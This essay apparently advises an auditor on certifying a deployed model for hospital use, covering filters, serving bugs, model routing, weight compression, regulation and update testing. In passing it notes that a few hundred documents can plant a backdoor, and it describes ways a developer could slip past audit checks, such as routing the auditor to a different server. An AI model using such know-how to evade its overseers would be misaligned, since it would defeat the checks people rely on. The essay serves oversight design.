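Much of the safety that users attribute to a model can come from the filters around it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that an input filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes two protections used when other companies' software calls the model: filters, and a fixed opening to the system prompt that restates the safety policy. If Marsh tested a model only with such protections in place, its certificate would attribute their effects to the weights. Someone could then run the same weights without the filters, and the product could be more dangerous even though the hash of the weights still matched.

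In spring 2026, Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, got worse for many users over about six weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of testing had found no harm from that instruction, but when the company later ran a broader set of tests, two models did 3 percent worse on one of them.

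InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the changes affected neither the weights nor the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. An auditor testing the models through the API would therefore have found nothing wrong. Marsh needs to run its tests through the same product the hospitals use.

The faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 were in the systems that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

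- From 5 August, some requests for the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but 16 percent in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, which is how Thai and Chinese characters got into English answers.
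- In the same week, new code for choosing tokens exposed a flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. With certain batch sizes, the most likely token could drop out of consideration.

Nothing in Anthropic's account of the second and third faults suggests that the weights changed, so they would have passed a hash check. They might have passed during the first fault too, but Anthropic does not say whether the long-text servers held the same weights.

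Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. The other two faults did not affect those services. A test that found no faults on one service would therefore have been poor evidence about another. The compiler fault also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on, so an auditor's measuring tool could make a similar fault disappear. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

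### Deliberate switching between models

Developers also route requests to different models on purpose. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that automated checks look for risky requests in biology, cybersecurity and AI development. Claude's apps normally rerun a flagged request on a less capable Opus model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Through the API, a flagged request stops unless the customer has set up a fallback.

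The biology checks cover toxicology and drug design, so an innocent question from a pharmacist might trigger them. A file or web page that the model reads can also trigger them. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, even if the later questions are harmless. Constellation Research reported that the downgrades caused a backlash when Fable 5 launched, and that Anthropic said it would show users each switch.

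If Alder did the same, a certificate for its main model would not cover answers from the fallback. Forbidding the fallback could make the service less safe, however, if the stronger model then answered the dangerous requests. Marsh could instead certify both models and the rule for switching between them, and require Alder to identify which weights produced each answer.

### A different hash with the same model

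The hash of a weights file can also change while the weights stay the same, for example if Alder splits the file into pieces for several chips or stores the same numbers in another order. Marsh can avoid these false mismatches by hashing the numbers themselves, layer by layer in a fixed order, instead of the file.

Compressing the weights does change the numbers. In a simple 8-bit scheme, the software divides each weight *w* in a group by a scale *s* and rounds to a whole number:

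*q* = round(*w* / *s*), where *s* = (largest weight in the group, ignoring signs) / 127.

The chip later uses *s* × *q* in place of *w*. If the largest weight is 0.635, then *s* is 0.005. A weight of 0.1234 becomes 25, so the chip uses 0.125. No weight in the group changes by more than 0.0025.

This conversion involves no randomness, so Marsh can repeat it on the certified weights and check that it gets the same compressed file. Marsh should still repeat its most important tests on the compressed version, which may behave differently, as Solberg's whole-number model did. Alder could reduce any difference by training the model for 8-bit arithmetic from the start, as Donaghy and colleagues did with Open-1B.

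### What the certificate should name

Marsh has three main options.

| What the certificate names | What makes it stop matching | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The weights only | Any change to a weight, including compression | It does not cover prompts, filters, tools or routing |
| The weights, serving software and exact settings | Any update, including a security fix | It may lapse within days |
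| The weights and a range of permitted configurations | A change outside the range | Marsh must establish that the whole range is acceptable |

A certificate that named the exact software would no longer have matched the software in use once Anthropic deployed its faulty code in August 2025. The mismatch would have prompted a new test, though Anthropic's experience suggests the test might have found nothing. Marsh would also have to check that the installed software matched source code it had read, which specialists at Huawei's British centre struggled to do.

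A range is difficult to test because it contains many combinations. Three number formats, four system prompts, three sets of tools and two filter settings make 72. Testing each setting separately would take fewer tests but could miss harmful combinations. Anthropic found that its instruction to write shorter answers, combined with other changes to the prompt, hurt Claude Code.

A range still seems most practical for Alder, provided it is narrow where the risk is high. The certificate could specify the filters, tools and fallback models exactly, and let each hospital add its own instructions within limits Marsh had tested. An attested server could then include a hash of its settings in the signed report.

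### When the law treats a changed model as new

The EU has different rules for models and for the systems built from them. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as beginning with the main pretraining run. Any later development by the same company "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". Alder could completely retrain the model's safety behaviour, and the Commission would still consider it the same model.

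This prevents a company from renaming a model to escape its duties, which include keeping its documentation current and, for the most powerful models, assessing risks continuously. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) commits its signatories to documenting updated versions and keeping the earlier documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. But a certificate that used the Commission's definition of a model could cover weights Marsh had never tested.

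A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company modifying the model cannot find out or estimate the original training computation, the threshold for the most powerful models is a third of 10²⁵ operations, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

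The amount of computation is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, yet training on them takes a negligible share of a large model's training computation. The test may be a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but Marsh could not use it to decide whether old test results still held.

Under *Recital 128* of the AI Act, a high-risk system counts as new and needs a new assessment "whenever a change occurs which may affect the compliance" of the system with the Act, or when its intended purpose changes. The recital's examples are a change of operating system or software architecture. Either could leave the weights untouched, so an approval can lapse while the hash stays the same. However, a system that keeps learning after release does not count as new if the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment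 covered them, so its approval can survive a change in the hash.

How a system is used matters as well as its software. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system designed for ordinary purposes may become high-risk when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area.

Illinois leaves more of the decision to the developer. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a transparency report whenever a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The Act does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

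The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the framework requirement starts a year later. The law does not require developers with revenue of $500 million or less to publish a framework. The annual auditor can check whether a large developer followed its own rule, but the developer could easily comply by writing a lenient one.

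### Slot machines and medical devices

Casino regulators have long checked that slot machines run the approved version of secret software. In Nevada and many other places, a slot machine's manufacturer must submit its program to a government or independent laboratory. The laboratory tests the program and records a signature of the approved version, usually a hash. A modified program needs new approval. An inspector can later open a machine on the casino floor, read its program with separate equipment and compare the signatures. GLI-11, a technical standard that many regulators use, requires machines to allow this outside check, so the inspector doesn't have to rely on the machine's own program to report the result.

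Some programs include several payout settings. The laboratory has tested them all and the casino may use any of them, so an inspector has to check the setting as well as the program.

The system still depends on honest inspectors. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's gaming regulator, secretly altered slot machines so that they paid out after a particular sequence of coins.

A matching signature is strong evidence of how a slot machine will pay, because a laboratory can calculate the machine's average payout from its program. No similar calculation is possible from a language model's weights, so a matching hash is much weaker evidence of what the model will do.

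Since December 2022, federal law has let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve changes to a medical device before they are made. The device's maker submits a "predetermined change control plan", and once the FDA has authorised it, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application. In guidance on AI devices finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the changes, set out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA says the changes should be specific, limited in number and testable by the maker, and the device must keep its intended use.

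For example, a company whose software detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the result only if its accuracy stayed above an agreed minimum. A chatbot that answers any question has no single measure of accuracy. Alder's hospital product is better suited to such a plan, because Marsh could define the approved uses and test each one.

### Updates every few weeks

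Brundage and colleagues' lowest level of audit takes a few weeks, so a model updated every few weeks might be out of date by the time its audit was finished. A change plan would let Marsh do the full audit once. The plan might permit compression, revised drug information and minor fine-tuning if each new version passed a shorter set of secret tests before release. A newly pretrained model would need another full audit.

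Marsh should compare each version with the one it originally certified. If it compared each version only with the one before and allowed a loss of half a point each time, 12 updates could lower the score by six points without any update failing.

Frequent testing also makes mistakes more likely. If the test wrongly fails 5 percent of acceptable updates and Alder releases one every two weeks, Alder has about a 74 percent chance of at least one wrongful failure in a year. Alder would want the right to try again, but a bad update with a 5 percent chance of passing each test has about a 14 percent chance of passing at least one of three. A public log of failed attempts would discourage such retries.

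The casino inspector's visit is harder to replace, because the slot machine an inspector opens is the one customers play, whereas Alder could show Marsh one server and send the pharmacist's question to another. With attested serving, the hospital's software could replace the visit by comparing the server's weights and settings with Marsh's approved list at every connection. Without it, Marsh would have to rely on re-running logged answers.

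Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding include its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They would combine this with continuous automated monitoring for changes in a service's behaviour and configuration. Alder's certificate could lapse as soon as Alder served weights outside the plan, removed a filter or added an untested tool. It could also expire on a fixed date, in case nobody had noticed a change.

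Urgent repairs need an exception, because otherwise Alder would have a reason to leave a known fault in place to keep its certificate. Anthropic, for example, ended the misrouting in 2025 by changing its routing software, and a certificate that named the old software would have lapsed even though the change improved the service. The plan could let Alder make emergency fixes, or return to an earlier certified version, if Alder told Marsh immediately and submitted the change for testing within a few days.
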